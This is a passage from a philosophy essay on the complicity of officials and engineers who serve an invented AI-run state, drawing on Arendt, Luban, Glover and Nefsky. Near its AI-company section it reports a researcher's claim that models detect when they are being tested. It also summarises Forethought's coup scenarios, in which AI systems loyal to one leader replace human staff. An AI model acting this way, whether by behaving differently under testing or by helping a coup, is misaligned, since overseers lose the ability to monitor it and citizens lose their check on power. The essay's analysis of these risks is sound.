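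The judge's question has force only if the defendant could have left. Arendt is also strict about what counts as having no choice. She cites the writer Mary McCarthy's point that a man who points a gun at you and orders you to kill your friend is merely tempting you. The law may excuse somebody who gives in, Arendt says, but the threat does not justify the killing. That seems right, though somebody who gives in may deserve very little blame. The official faces no such threat, since he would lose only his salary by leaving.

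Arendt points out that when a defendant blames his superior, the superior may be put on trial too. Under an AI-run order, an official may have no human superior to blame. Arendt called bureaucracy the rule of nobody, which was an exaggeration when humans issued every order but might be literally true of rule by an AI system. This doesn't improve the official's defence, because the court is asking why he himself kept signing.

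### Obedience as support

Arendt also rejects the defence that officials merely obeyed. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody, however powerful, can carry out a large undertaking without other people's help.
2. A child who refuses to obey is helpless, but when officials refuse, it is the ruler who is helpless.
3. So what looks like an adult's obedience to a ruler is really support for a common enterprise.
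4. We should therefore ask an official why he supported the regime, not why he obeyed it.

Around the same time, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that most of the ordinary Americans in his experiments would give a stranger what they believed were strong electric shocks if a scientist told them to. Milgram thought this confirmed Arendt's account of Eichmann. Johannes Lang disagrees in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014). He reads Arendt as seeing submission to authority as a political act, by which a person accepts the authority's right to demand compliance. He also thinks she was torn between holding people responsible for submitting and recognising how readily they do it.

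"Support" can mean helping a regime or approving of it, and Arendt's argument shows only that officials help it. An official who thinks the system has no right to rule, but signs its documents because he needs the money, helps it without accepting its authority. He is still complicit because, as Lepora and Goodin rightly argue, knowingly helping is enough. But we cannot infer what he believes from his signature.

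A more serious difficulty is that the ruler is helpless only if many people refuse. Arendt is surely right that a dictatorship would be in trouble if enough people withdrew their support, but one official's resignation might change nothing. His share of the responsibility for keeping the regime going has to come from what he does, not from what all the officials could do together.

Arendt's argument also depends on rulers needing people, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will change this. If the system can send the notices itself, the official's refusal would leave it as strong as before, so his position is closer to the child's than to that of Hitler's civil servants. The argument applies best to the years of the handover, when ministries still need staff to make the system work. An official who helps to install it at that stage is supporting it in Arendt's full sense.

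Arendt accepts complete powerlessness as an excuse, but she offers it to people who withdrew from public life and were called irresponsible for it. She thinks they had no duty to take responsibility for the world, because that requires at least a little power. If an official says he is powerless, that is a reason for him to resign rather than keep signing documents.

### Against choosing the lesser evil

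Those who stayed in office often said that they had prevented worse, while the people who left had cared only about staying innocent themselves. Arendt replies that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose evil. She also thinks that totalitarian governments exploit the argument. The persecution of the Jews proceeded in small steps, and officials accepted each one because refusing to co-operate would supposedly make things worse, until things could not get any worse.

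This can happen to somebody who reasons carefully. In an invented example, a ministry asks an official to sign 10 evictions and warns that it will order 15 if he refuses. He signs, and five families keep their homes. The next year the choice is between 20 and 30, and the year after that between 50 and 60. By his own count he has saved 25 families in three years, and he may have judged each choice correctly. But evictions have risen from 10 to 50 a year. His count compares what happened with what the ministry threatened, so the ministry can increase the number he appears to have saved by making larger threats.

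This is a good reason to distrust the argument, but it does not show that refusing would have worked better. If the ministry had carried out its threats, 25 more families would have lost their homes. Arendt's point about forgetting is a prediction about how people behave, and there may be exceptions. She also limits most of her claims to totalitarian governments, which demand that everyone in public life accept their principles. The invented country seriously wrongs a small minority, but it is not obvious that every job in it is equally tainted.

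Arendt also notes that most of the people who used this defence were civil servants who had not plotted against Hitler. Both the Nazi regime and the later West German government needed their expertise. She concedes that staying might have made political sense if they had at least tried to overthrow the Nazi regime in its early stages.

In her account, the people who refused to take part did not expect to change anything. They asked whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things, and decided that they could not live with being murderers. Their refusal is admirable, but if the official resigns to keep his conscience clear, four more families may be evicted every year, and he might find that difficult to live with as well.

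### Two lawyers in the Third Reich

Luban, who says he was at first inclined to agree with Arendt, tested her view on two lawyers who stayed in their jobs under Hitler. He reasoned that if officials could do real good even under that regime, her advice would be too strict for officials in less evil governments.

Bernhard Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's specialist on Jewish matters. In September 1935 he flew to Nuremberg at short notice to help draft laws that Hitler wanted to announce at the party rally. The Nuremberg Laws made Jews second-class nationals, so it mattered greatly who counted as a Jew. An earlier law had required only one Jewish grandparent, and party radicals now wanted one great-grandparent to be enough. Lösener argued for a narrower definition and eventually got one that generally required three Jewish grandparents.

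He spent much of the next few years defending that definition. He later claimed he had spared as many as 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent from persecution under the laws. He also said he had persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, not to deport Jews with non-Jewish spouses, which by his estimate saved 20,000 lives. He met individual Jews who needed help and pointed out loopholes to them. If he had quit, he wrote, a zealous party member would have taken his place and done far more harm.

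Lösener also co-wrote the official commentary on the laws. Later he drafted a letter, which his superior Wilhelm Stuckart signed, recommending the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He defended this as a way to save them from death, and said that he and Stuckart had first made sure that the sterilisation was technically impossible. Shortly before Christmas 1941 he learned of the mass murder of deported German Jews near Riga and asked for a transfer. The transfer took 15 months, and he kept handling urgent business at the same desk until then. In 1944 he sheltered a man wanted for the plot to kill Hitler, and the Gestapo arrested Lösener.

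Luban accepts that Lösener probably saved lives but doubts his figures, because they count people on registers and exemption on paper did not guarantee safety. Many of the roughly 20,000 Jews who survived in Germany did so by hiding. Himmler may have had his own reasons for sparing the mixed marriages, and if Germany had won the war, the regime would very likely have come for the exempted people too. Lösener also said little about what he did in his ten years in the post besides arguing over definitions.

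Count Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start and never joined the party. In 1939 he became a legal adviser in the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, where he tried to make the armed forces comply with international law. He was once outvoted 25 to one on a question of economic warfare, but he went to his chief the next day and won within two more days. In 1941 he stopped a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed. He later delayed the conscription of Dutch, French and Belgian civilians for forced labour, and estimated that he had given many hundreds of thousands of people another ten days of normal life.

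Moltke often failed to stop the measures he opposed. He shamed his superior into opposing Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos, but the order stood. In November 1941 he argued alone against 24 others and halted a decree from Lösener's ministry that would make German Jews abroad stateless, including those whom the regime had deported. The decree is dated less than three weeks after that meeting, so he can only have delayed it.

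Outside his job, Moltke organised a secret group, the Kreisau Circle, to plan a Germany without Hitler. The regime executed him in January 1945. He claimed much less for himself than Lösener did. In one letter to his wife, he asked how he could know about the murders in the east, sit in a heated flat drinking tea, and not become guilty too. But he never resigned, because he believed that decent people had a duty to keep crime within bounds, and that those who evaded this duty were guiltier than the criminals.

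### Why Luban thinks Arendt is too simple

Luban considers four reasons why an official might have to quit. Staying may do no good. A resignation in protest may inspire others. The job may corrupt the official's judgement, and seeing him at his desk every day may persuade other people that nothing very terrible is happening. Luban thinks none of these reasons was decisive for Lösener or Moltke. Both prevented some definite harm, the record contains no evidence that their resignations would have started a movement, and both kept the principles they had started with.

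Luban takes the last reason most seriously because he thinks it mattered most to Arendt. Friedrich Reck, an aristocrat who hated the Nazis and followed the news closely, wrote in his diary that Moltke and his kind had provided cover for the regime's crimes for years. Reck almost certainly knew nothing of what Moltke did at work. If Reck could mistake him for a supporter, people with less interest in politics could easily do the same. Luban nevertheless thinks that the concrete good the two lawyers did far outweighed this harm. Arendt's advice to go home would bring down the regime if everyone took it, but very few people will.

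This is convincing about Moltke, whose work consisted of trying to prevent crimes, but less so about Lösener. He began by narrowing a racial definition and later drafted a proposal to sterilise people. Even if he privately hoped that nothing would come of the proposal, he looks a good deal like the person Arendt warned about. Most of the evidence that his conscience survived intact comes from Lösener himself. Luban also believes that writing racism into law prepared the public for something far more extreme, which is very close to Arendt's claim that lesser evils train people to accept greater ones.

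Luban's study of the two men shows that staying can be right, which refutes the rule that it never is. But he does not claim that they were typical, and his study cannot show how often staying works, because officials who stayed for good reasons and achieved nothing rarely left records that would attract study.

Administrators who are justified in staying are still responsible for the harm they help to do. Lösener helped to write clauses that persecuted people and clauses that spared people, and Luban argues that the clauses that spared people do not cancel the others. He cites the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes bad compromises from rotten ones, which nobody should ever make. Margalit thinks compromising with Nazis to save people from death and humiliation is bad but not rotten.

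### Conditions for staying

Luban ends with several conditions that an official must meet if the lesser-evil argument is to succeed:

- He keeps trying to do some good, or at least to prevent some definite evil. If he stays and becomes complacent, he loses the defence.
- He is willing to be disloyal to his superiors and does not keep postponing his resistance until something more important comes along.
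- His own moral judgement remains firm. Luban suspects that acting on it is what keeps it firm, partly because somebody who has objected in public finds it embarrassing to back down.
- He has room for manoeuvre. In practice this requires allies, or at least people who sympathise and keep quiet.

The condition about postponing resistance draws on James Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War. Thomson described an "effectiveness trap" in which people keep silent today to preserve their influence for a bigger issue, then do the same when that issue arrives. Moltke mostly avoided the trap by objecting at once, often alone. He found that others would sometimes take a stand after he had, so he created some of his own room for manoeuvre. Luban agrees with Arendt that an official who has no such room and cannot create any should leave.

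The official in the invented country meets some of these conditions. At 100,000 a family, the four notices he loses save families 400,000 a year. But he should check that fewer families are evicted overall. If the system has a target and evicts four other families instead, he has only changed who suffers, and he would be making Lösener's mistake of counting people on paper.

He also has to use the freedom his job gives him. Losing four notices takes very little time, and an official who does it every January and then stops thinking about the other 46 has become complacent. He could warn families before their notices arrive, or keep copies of the files in case a court hears their claims. If he starts losing only one notice a year so as not to waste his luck, he has fallen into Thomson's trap.

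How the official chooses the four families is also a problem, because he can spare whomever he pleases and nobody can appeal. This gives him a small version of the system's own power. He might favour people he knows, or people who remind him of his parents. Drawing lots would be fairer, and so would putting families with a seriously ill member first.

The greatest difference from Moltke is that the official resists in secret. His colleagues see only that he signs, which encourages them to sign too. If all 100 officials each lost four notices a year, 400 families would keep their homes, but he cannot suggest this to anyone without risking the four families he can save alone. Moltke could also change the outcome by persuading an admiral. As long as the system ignores objections, the official can use the discretion he finds in it but can hardly create more, except among his colleagues.

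So his defence is fairly good as long as he does all he safely can. It makes his decision to stay reasonable, but he remains complicit in the 46 evictions he signs.

### When software checks every notice

The defence depends on the missing notices going undetected. Suppose one lost notice in ten is discovered, and the official loses his job when that happens. On average he will save nine families first, which takes a little over two years at four a year. If half of the lost notices are discovered, the average falls to one family. If software checks every notice against the register of flats, he will save no families.

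The official might still be able to sign late. If the rules allow ten days for each signature and he always takes all ten, his 50 families gain a total of 500 days in their homes. Successes of this kind cheered Moltke up. Once the software also enforces a one-hour limit, the official can't do even this, and by Luban's reasoning he should leave his post.

He was losing only four notices a year so that he could keep his post and lose four more the next year. If the checks begin in a month and he means to resign anyway, that reason for caution no longer applies, and he can lose every notice on his desk before he goes. The system will probably reissue most of them, but the families will have had some warning and a few more weeks.

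If the system can check every eviction notice, it can presumably also send them out without the official's signature. The signature would then mainly reassure families and the public that a person had looked at the case. An official who stayed would make the evictions seem to involve human judgement without being able to exercise any. He would be doing the harm Arendt had in mind and none of the good that Luban weighed against it.

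Under human rulers, administrators often had some freedom to act because supervision was poor or supervisors were sympathetic. Stuckart protected Lösener to some extent. The Abwehr kept its own staff files, which partly shielded Moltke from the Gestapo. Comprehensive auditing by software could remove both kinds of protection, since it misses less than a human inspector and replaces supervisors who might privately doubt the policy.

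Auditing is a problem in the invented country because it would enforce the rule on officials while nobody could correct the rule. In an ordinary state, an official who thinks a rule unjust can complain to somebody with the power to change it. Auditing is not wrong in itself, since the same software would also catch an official who took bribes to lose notices.

It also affects the engineer. If her employer asks her to install the auditing software, she can no longer say that she only keeps a general system running, because this module removes the last chance some families have. She cannot know how many families, because officials hide what they do, and the number could be anything from none to 400 a year. She should at least ask what the software is for, and she has a better reason to refuse this task than most of her others.

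### Staff at AI companies

The closest present-day case is people who work at AI companies and think their work is dangerous. Like the administrators, they face a choice between staying to make an enterprise safer and refusing to help with it. The comparison is limited, because these companies are not criminal regimes, their staff can resign and criticise them in public, and the harm the staff fear most has not happened and may never happen. Even the Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023), which draws on Arendt to criticise the industry severely, says that AI developers are not committing evil in the way that Eichmann did.

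On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The first signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

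The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. It argues that society may need the option to take more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and points out that it asks for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

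Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its basic knowledge from very large amounts of data. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI.

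Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that can improve themselves. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners if the pressure to race continued. He also said models were becoming harder to monitor because they can detect when they are being tested. So he objected more to the race itself than to anything Anthropic had already done. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

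Coxon also tried to explain why his colleagues stay, in an account given in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He says many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves. Coxon thinks this requires extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. He left, and some of those who stayed would no doubt describe their reasons differently. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar belief across the industry, that no company can risk slowing down alone.

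Luban's conditions apply unevenly to these people. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour and can delay a release is trying to prevent harm through their ordinary work, as Moltke was. A pretraining researcher who stays to be a cautious voice has to make the models more capable in the meantime. To justify that, he should be able to point to something his caution has changed. Having raised concerns is a weak justification if the company did not change what it was doing.

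The letter shows that worried staff have far more allies than Lösener or Moltke had, some of them at the top of their companies. Signing it is a mild form of open dissent. But an employee who signs and then does exactly the same work as before has not met the condition of continually trying to prevent harm. Executives who signed have more to justify, because they can change what their own companies do without waiting for a government. Their best answer is that slowing down alone would only let someone less careful take the lead.

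Money makes it harder for people to judge their own reasons. An employee whose shares are about to vest has a motive to find another reason to stay, and he will have the same motive when the next batch is due. This adds a financial incentive to the trap Thomson described. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which makes his warning more credible as testimony. It does not make his forecast more accurate, and people who keep their shares may also be right about the danger.

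Leaving publicly is also more useful in a free country. Luban found no sign that a resignation by either of the two lawyers he discusses would have inspired others, and neither could have published his reasons under Hitler. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills. Those views don't guarantee a change in policy, but the chance to influence people outside the company is a reason to quit that officials in the Third Reich hardly had. But if a company's most worried employees leave, the colleagues who remain may worry less.

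Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", not simply to resign, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports. Staff could do this by saying in advance what they would refuse to work on, such as a large training run that outside experts had not reviewed. If several hundred people made the same promise, none of them would have to rely on the effect of resigning alone. Arendt's claim that the powerful are helpless without support is largely true of AI companies today, because they still need their researchers. It will become less true as AI systems take over more of the research, so such a promise would have more effect now than later.

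## The defence that the harm would happen anyway

The lesser-evil argument is open only to an official who does the job less harmfully than somebody else would. Most people in his position can't claim that. They are more likely to say that the families will lose their homes whoever signs the notices. This is the replaceability argument, and it goes roughly like this:

1. If I refuse, another person or a program will do my part.
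2. The victims will then fare just as they would have if I had done it.
3. An act that changes nothing for its victims is not wrong.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do my part.

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discusses scientists who use this argument to justify working on chemical weapons, and people who used it to defend British arms sales to South Africa. He points out that it would excuse almost any job, since somebody else is always willing to be a hired killer or a police torturer. Few people accept it in those cases, but it is hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences.

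### Whether a replacement would do the same

People often assert premise 1 without checking it. If the ministry takes three months to fill the official's post and nobody covers for him, about a dozen notices will sit on his desk in the meantime.

A replacement may also do the job differently. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes this research, but if he refuses, the post will go to a man who will pursue it more enthusiastically. Any future victims may therefore fare worse if George refuses, so a utilitarian would tell him to accept.

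Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. Utilitarians hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, but George would not make the other man develop weapons. He would only leave him an opportunity, which the man would take for his own reasons. If George has to give up a conviction central to his life whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

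Even Williams does not treat integrity as always decisive. In his other example, soldiers will kill 20 captives unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams supposes that Jim probably should. One difference is that the captives are in front of Jim, begging him to accept, while nobody can say who would benefit from slower weapons research. The official knows the names and addresses of his 50 families, but his signature would not save any of them, whereas Jim could save 19 captives by shooting one.

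Glover thinks a consequentialist can often reach George's conclusion without appealing to integrity, by counting side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work may find something useful to do instead. If he refuses on principle, he does a little to discredit the field among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive his employer for years, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admits that, even counting these effects, a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

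Refusals during the Watergate scandal show how much the side effects of refusing can matter. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening. Forethought lists the episode among its examples of officials checking power by refusing to comply. The replaceability argument was correct about the immediate result, since the prosecutor still lost his job. But the refusals made it obvious that the order was improper, and the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor before he left office within ten months.

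### Whether an act that changes nothing can be wrong

Derek Parfit argued against premise 3 in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, which resembles Lawson's attackers, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If an act that makes no difference cannot be wrong, neither of them did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody, even if it makes no difference by itself.

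Replacement is slightly different, because the replacement acts only if the official does not. Suppose a program would sign any notice the officials left unsigned. Even if every official had refused, the families would still have lost their homes, so it isn't clear that the officials' acts together made anything worse. Gardner's causal account handles this case more easily, because the official's signature is part of how the families were evicted and the unused program is not. On this account, he is complicit whether or not he was replaceable.

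So the argument does not show that the official is innocent. It may still affect what he ought to do, because he has less reason to give up his salary if doing so helps nobody. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo describes a problem with relying on this reasoning alone. If the effects of an act give nobody a reason to avoid it, everyone can act on the reasons they have and together bring about something terrible.

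Glover, following David Lyons, doubts that it helps to reply by asking the official what would happen if everybody refused, because the answer depends on how we describe what everybody is doing. If all 100 officials refused, the office might have to close. But this official is in a situation where hardly anyone else will refuse. If everyone in that situation refused, the result would be the same as if he refused alone.

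Some acts seem to change nothing only because their effects are too small to notice. In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the bowls are empty again. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If the official resigns and the extra work delays each of the 5,000 evictions by one hour, no family will think much of it, but on Glover's principle the combined delay of about 208 days still counts.

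The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp cut-off, as in an election. Glover accepts that when a candidate wins by 1,000 votes, no single vote made a difference to who won.

Julia Nefsky thinks such a vote can still have helped. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), she argues that people wrongly assume an act can make progress towards an outcome only if it makes a difference. Many people vote because they think it does something towards getting their candidate elected, without imagining that their vote will decide the result, and Nefsky thinks they are right.

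*The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) sets out Nefsky's (2017) conditions. An act can help to bring about an outcome only if the outcome might fail to occur partly because too few people act, and might occur partly because enough of them do. If passengers are bailing out a sinking ship with buckets but infallible pumps are about to start anyway, their bailing doesn't help, because the ship would stay afloat without it.

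On this account, the official's refusal can help as long as it is still uncertain whether enough people will refuse for the evictions to stop. His refusal does not have to be decisive. Asker argues that the account fails the standards Nefsky applies to her rivals, including that a reason to act must be strong enough to outweigh minor inconvenience. This is a fair worry here, since resigning demands far more of him than voting would. Nefsky's conditions cover when refusing could help, but not how much the official should sacrifice to do it.

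### Why rulers have needed other people

The number of refusals needed to stop the evictions depends on how many people the system needs. In the sixteenth century, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and will fall without a fight if they stop serving him. He thought they go on serving because five or six people who have the tyrant's ear profit from his rule, 600 more profit under them, and another 6,000 under those.

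The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a theory of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Rulers need people to run offices, supply goods, pass on information and punish the disobedient. All these people can withdraw their help by striking, boycotting or not carrying out orders. Arendt's claim that officials who obey a regime are really supporting it rests on the same idea.

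The theory has always worked better for some people than others. The families in the invented country have almost nothing to withdraw, because the system doesn't depend on them. The people who could stop the evictions are mostly officials, engineers and suppliers, who aren't losing their homes.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, describes a military coup in Ghana. Discontent was so widespread that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. They could not run the country well while so many people were unwilling to co-operate. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let a future junta replace people who won't co-operate.

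According to Forethought, AI systems loyal to one person could do the work of the soldiers, civil servants and other workers that even dictators now depend on. The ruler could then ignore strikes and do without the supporters who helped him take over. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the government and tells them to prioritise his instructions. Officials resign in protest, but he carries on and the courts allow it. The resignations may even suit him, since he wants to replace officials with AI systems.

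The report doesn't treat this as inevitable. It expects pressure on developers to build AI systems that obey both the law and their leaders, and it recommends training them to refuse to help with a coup. AI systems would then provide some of the old check on rulers. But systems that merely stay out of a coup would not be much of a safeguard. Davidson warns that a coup might succeed with only 10 per cent of the AI systems loyal to the plotters, if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis.

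### How many refusals would stop the evictions

Suppose the eviction office has 100 officials and needs at least 70 to operate. If 31 refuse, all 5,000 evictions a year stop. The ministry then automates the routine checks, so the office needs only 10 officials and 91 must refuse before it closes. Once a program can issue the notices by itself, the evictions will continue even if all 100 refuse.

One official's refusal is decisive only if it brings the total exactly to the threshold, so exactly 30 colleagues must refuse in the first case and 90 in the second. The table gives the chance of this, assuming that colleagues decide independently and are all equally likely to refuse.

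| Officials the office needs | Refusals that stop it | Chance of being decisive if each colleague is 30% likely to refuse | Chance of being decisive if each is 90% likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 31 | About 8.7% | Almost none, because the office stops without him |
| 10 | 91 | Almost none | About 13% |
| 0 | No number is enough | None | None |

In the scenario most favourable to acting early, the official has an 8.7 per cent chance of stopping 5,000 evictions, which would save about 434 families a year on average. He saves four a year by losing notices. After partial automation, he has a similar chance only if nearly all his colleagues are ready to refuse.

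These figures depend heavily on how likely his colleagues are to refuse. If each is only 10 per cent likely to refuse, his chance of being decisive at the first threshold falls to about one in 70 million. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) argues that if enough people are willing to co-operate to succeed together, none of them has good reason to be confident that one more contribution won't be decisive. That is a good reply to somebody who merely assumes his refusal would be wasted, but not to an official who has good evidence that most of his colleagues will keep signing.

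The calculation also leaves out the influence colleagues have on one another. Glover calls such effects spirals. A small party that wins more votes looks more likely to succeed, so more people vote for it next time. Suppose every two refusals in the office persuade one more official to refuse. If 16 officials refuse at first, another 8 follow, then 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 31. Reaching 91 this way would take about 46 initial refusals.

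The causal case against taking part therefore weakens as automation proceeds. If officials have a duty to refuse because refusal could stop the evictions, that duty falls mainly on those who can act early, while the office still needs most of them. After partial automation, their refusal could still help in Nefsky's sense, since 91 people might conceivably refuse, but success is much less likely. Once the program can do everything, the officials are like the passengers with buckets, except that here the machine guarantees the harm.

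### Objections to refusing early

An official who acts early can't be sure what is coming. The ministry may tell him that the new program will only check addresses, and that may be all it ever does. Suppose he thinks there is a one in five chance that the office will end up evicting 5,000 families a year without appeal. His refusal then spares about 87 families a year on average instead of 434. That is still far more than he would spare by waiting until he is certain, if by then the office needs only 10 people and 30 per cent of them would refuse.

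The official's colleagues are just as uncertain as he is, and few of them are likely to give up a salary over a program that checks addresses. Hindriks argues in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that people have an obligation to contribute only if success is likely enough and they can make it sufficiently more likely. An official who expects nobody to join him may meet neither condition.

He could do something that is less of a sacrifice than resigning. The officials could each promise to refuse if the ministry abolishes appeals, provided that at least 30 others make the same promise. If only 20 sign up, nobody loses a job. The promise would have to take effect while the office still needed 70 people, so the ministry could defeat it by automating first and abolishing appeals afterwards. The officials might therefore promise to refuse if the ministry automates, unless it first gives families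 a right of appeal that it can't easily take away.

Organising this would be risky, and the official may not know whom to approach. Davidson describes a similar problem among soldiers, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. During a coup, soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so they support whoever they expect the others to support. This is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. In the eviction office, 31 people might be willing to refuse but keep signing because each thinks the others approve.

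People who refuse may also leave the work to worse people. Suppose 20 officials each lose four notices a year, as the official in the example does, and all of them resign together. The office carries on with its other 80 people, and 80 more families a year lose their homes. But a larger refusal can be worth that risk. If 31 such officials refuse together, they give up the 124 families they were saving each year for a chance of saving all 5,000. Some might change their minds, or the ministry might find replacements in time, but the refusal needs only about a one in 40 chance of success to be worthwhile.

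This objection to early refusal is weaker than it seems, because the automation that makes the officials' refusal useless is also likely to detect the missing notices. Officials who stay so that they can keep losing notices may end up unable to save families or stop the office.

A refusal could also lead the ministry to automate sooner. If the ministry buys a program and resumes evictions after six months, the officials will have delayed about 2,500 evictions and lost their jobs. The delay matters to those families, and it may give the public time to object. But the delay would be worth less if the ministry then automated everything, because nobody could ever again stop the evictions by refusing. Officials who expect this should probably try to secure limits on automation before they refuse.

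Finally, machines still need owners, maintainers and suppliers. Suppose 20 engineers maintain the eviction program and it can't run with fewer than 12. Nine refusals would then stop it, even though refusals by all 100 officials would not. An engineer who never handles an eviction would have more power to prevent one than the official who signs the notices. The duty to refuse in order to prevent evictions therefore shifts from the officials towards the engineers, provided that the ministry can't easily replace engineers who refuse.

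Nine people can agree on a plan more easily than 91, but a ministry can watch nine people more closely and pay them very well. Like La Boétie's five or six favourites, they would have a large stake in the order they could bring down. Forethought expects sufficiently advanced AI to do physical work and AI development too, so the system might eventually maintain itself. Suppliers of electricity or computer chips might remain necessary for longer, especially if they are abroad.

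The shareholder's position is different because, if he sells his shares, somebody else buys them, probably at almost the same price. To use his influence, he has to vote against the evictions along with enough other owners, and he would lose that vote by selling.

### Refusing when it has no effect

If the program can issue every notice, the engineers can't stop it, and nobody outside the office will ever hear what the official did, his refusal will not help any family. He might still want to show the families that he is on their side. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, raises a difficulty for reasons of this kind. If the point of an act is to express concern, a person could do it just as well by holding up a banner. The official could therefore keep his post and express his concern by protesting outside the ministry on Saturdays.

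Williams's appeal to integrity gives him a reason not to sign, and a placard would not satisfy that reason. Glover discusses a similar idea, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a brave man should refuse to take part in lies, so that even if lies come into the world and dominate it, they do not do so through him.

Glover is suspicious of people who care this much about their own virtue. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which a wicked old woman is in a lake of fire. Her one good deed was to give a beggar an onion, and an angel tries to pull her out with it. When other sinners catch hold of her to escape too, she kicks them away because it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover thinks we can admire a man in Jim's position who can't bring himself to shoot. He would think differently of the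 man if he said that he had read an article by Williams and must preserve his integrity even though 19 people would die.

The objection is strong when other people suffer because someone refuses to take part in a wrong. George's refusal might speed up weapons research, and Jim's would mean that 19 more people die. But when the official's refusal changes nothing for the families, it harms only him and anyone who depends on his salary. Integrity is therefore easiest to defend as a reason for refusing when refusal is no longer useful.

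How much it should weigh is harder to say. If the official can find other work, he ought to stop signing, because he is still taking part in the evictions and gains little by it. On Kutz's principle, he remains accountable for them however little difference he makes. If his children would go hungry without the job, it is hard to insist that he resign when doing so would help nobody else. He would still be complicit but would have a good excuse.

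He should also be slow to believe that his refusal will have no effect. Glover has doubts about the Solzhenitsyn principle, but he thinks that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He adds that Solzhenitsyn's own example had effects in Russia that nobody could have calculated and that were worth the risk even in consequentialist terms. An official who has kept signing for years might still have some such effect by stopping, but stopping would not help the families he evicted while the office still needed 70 people.

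## Arguments for accepting the system's rule

The official's defences so far admit that the evictions are wrong. He might instead argue that the system has a right to rule, so signing its notices is his duty. A bailiff may have a duty to carry out a court order he thinks is mistaken, and the official could claim the same duty.

A de facto authority is a power that people generally obey, whether or not it has a right to rule. A legitimate authority has that right. The system in the invented country is a de facto authority, but the official needs it to be legitimate in a fairly strong sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a mere liberty to issue and enforce orders from a power to give people duties by issuing orders. A ruler could have the liberty without the power, and then nobody would have a duty to obey its orders.

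An order from a legitimate authority gives people a reason to act that does not depend on the order's merits. If the law sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, a driver should keep to it even on an empty road where 60 would be just as safe. If the system had legitimate authority, the official would not have to show that each eviction was a good idea.

### Consent

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody has a right to rule them without their agreement. As few people ever formally agree, he added that a person can consent tacitly, by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or merely travelling on its roads. A defender of the system could adapt this:

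1. People can take on a duty to obey by agreeing to it, and they can agree without saying so.
2. Anyone who stays in a country and uses what its rulers provide agrees to obey them.
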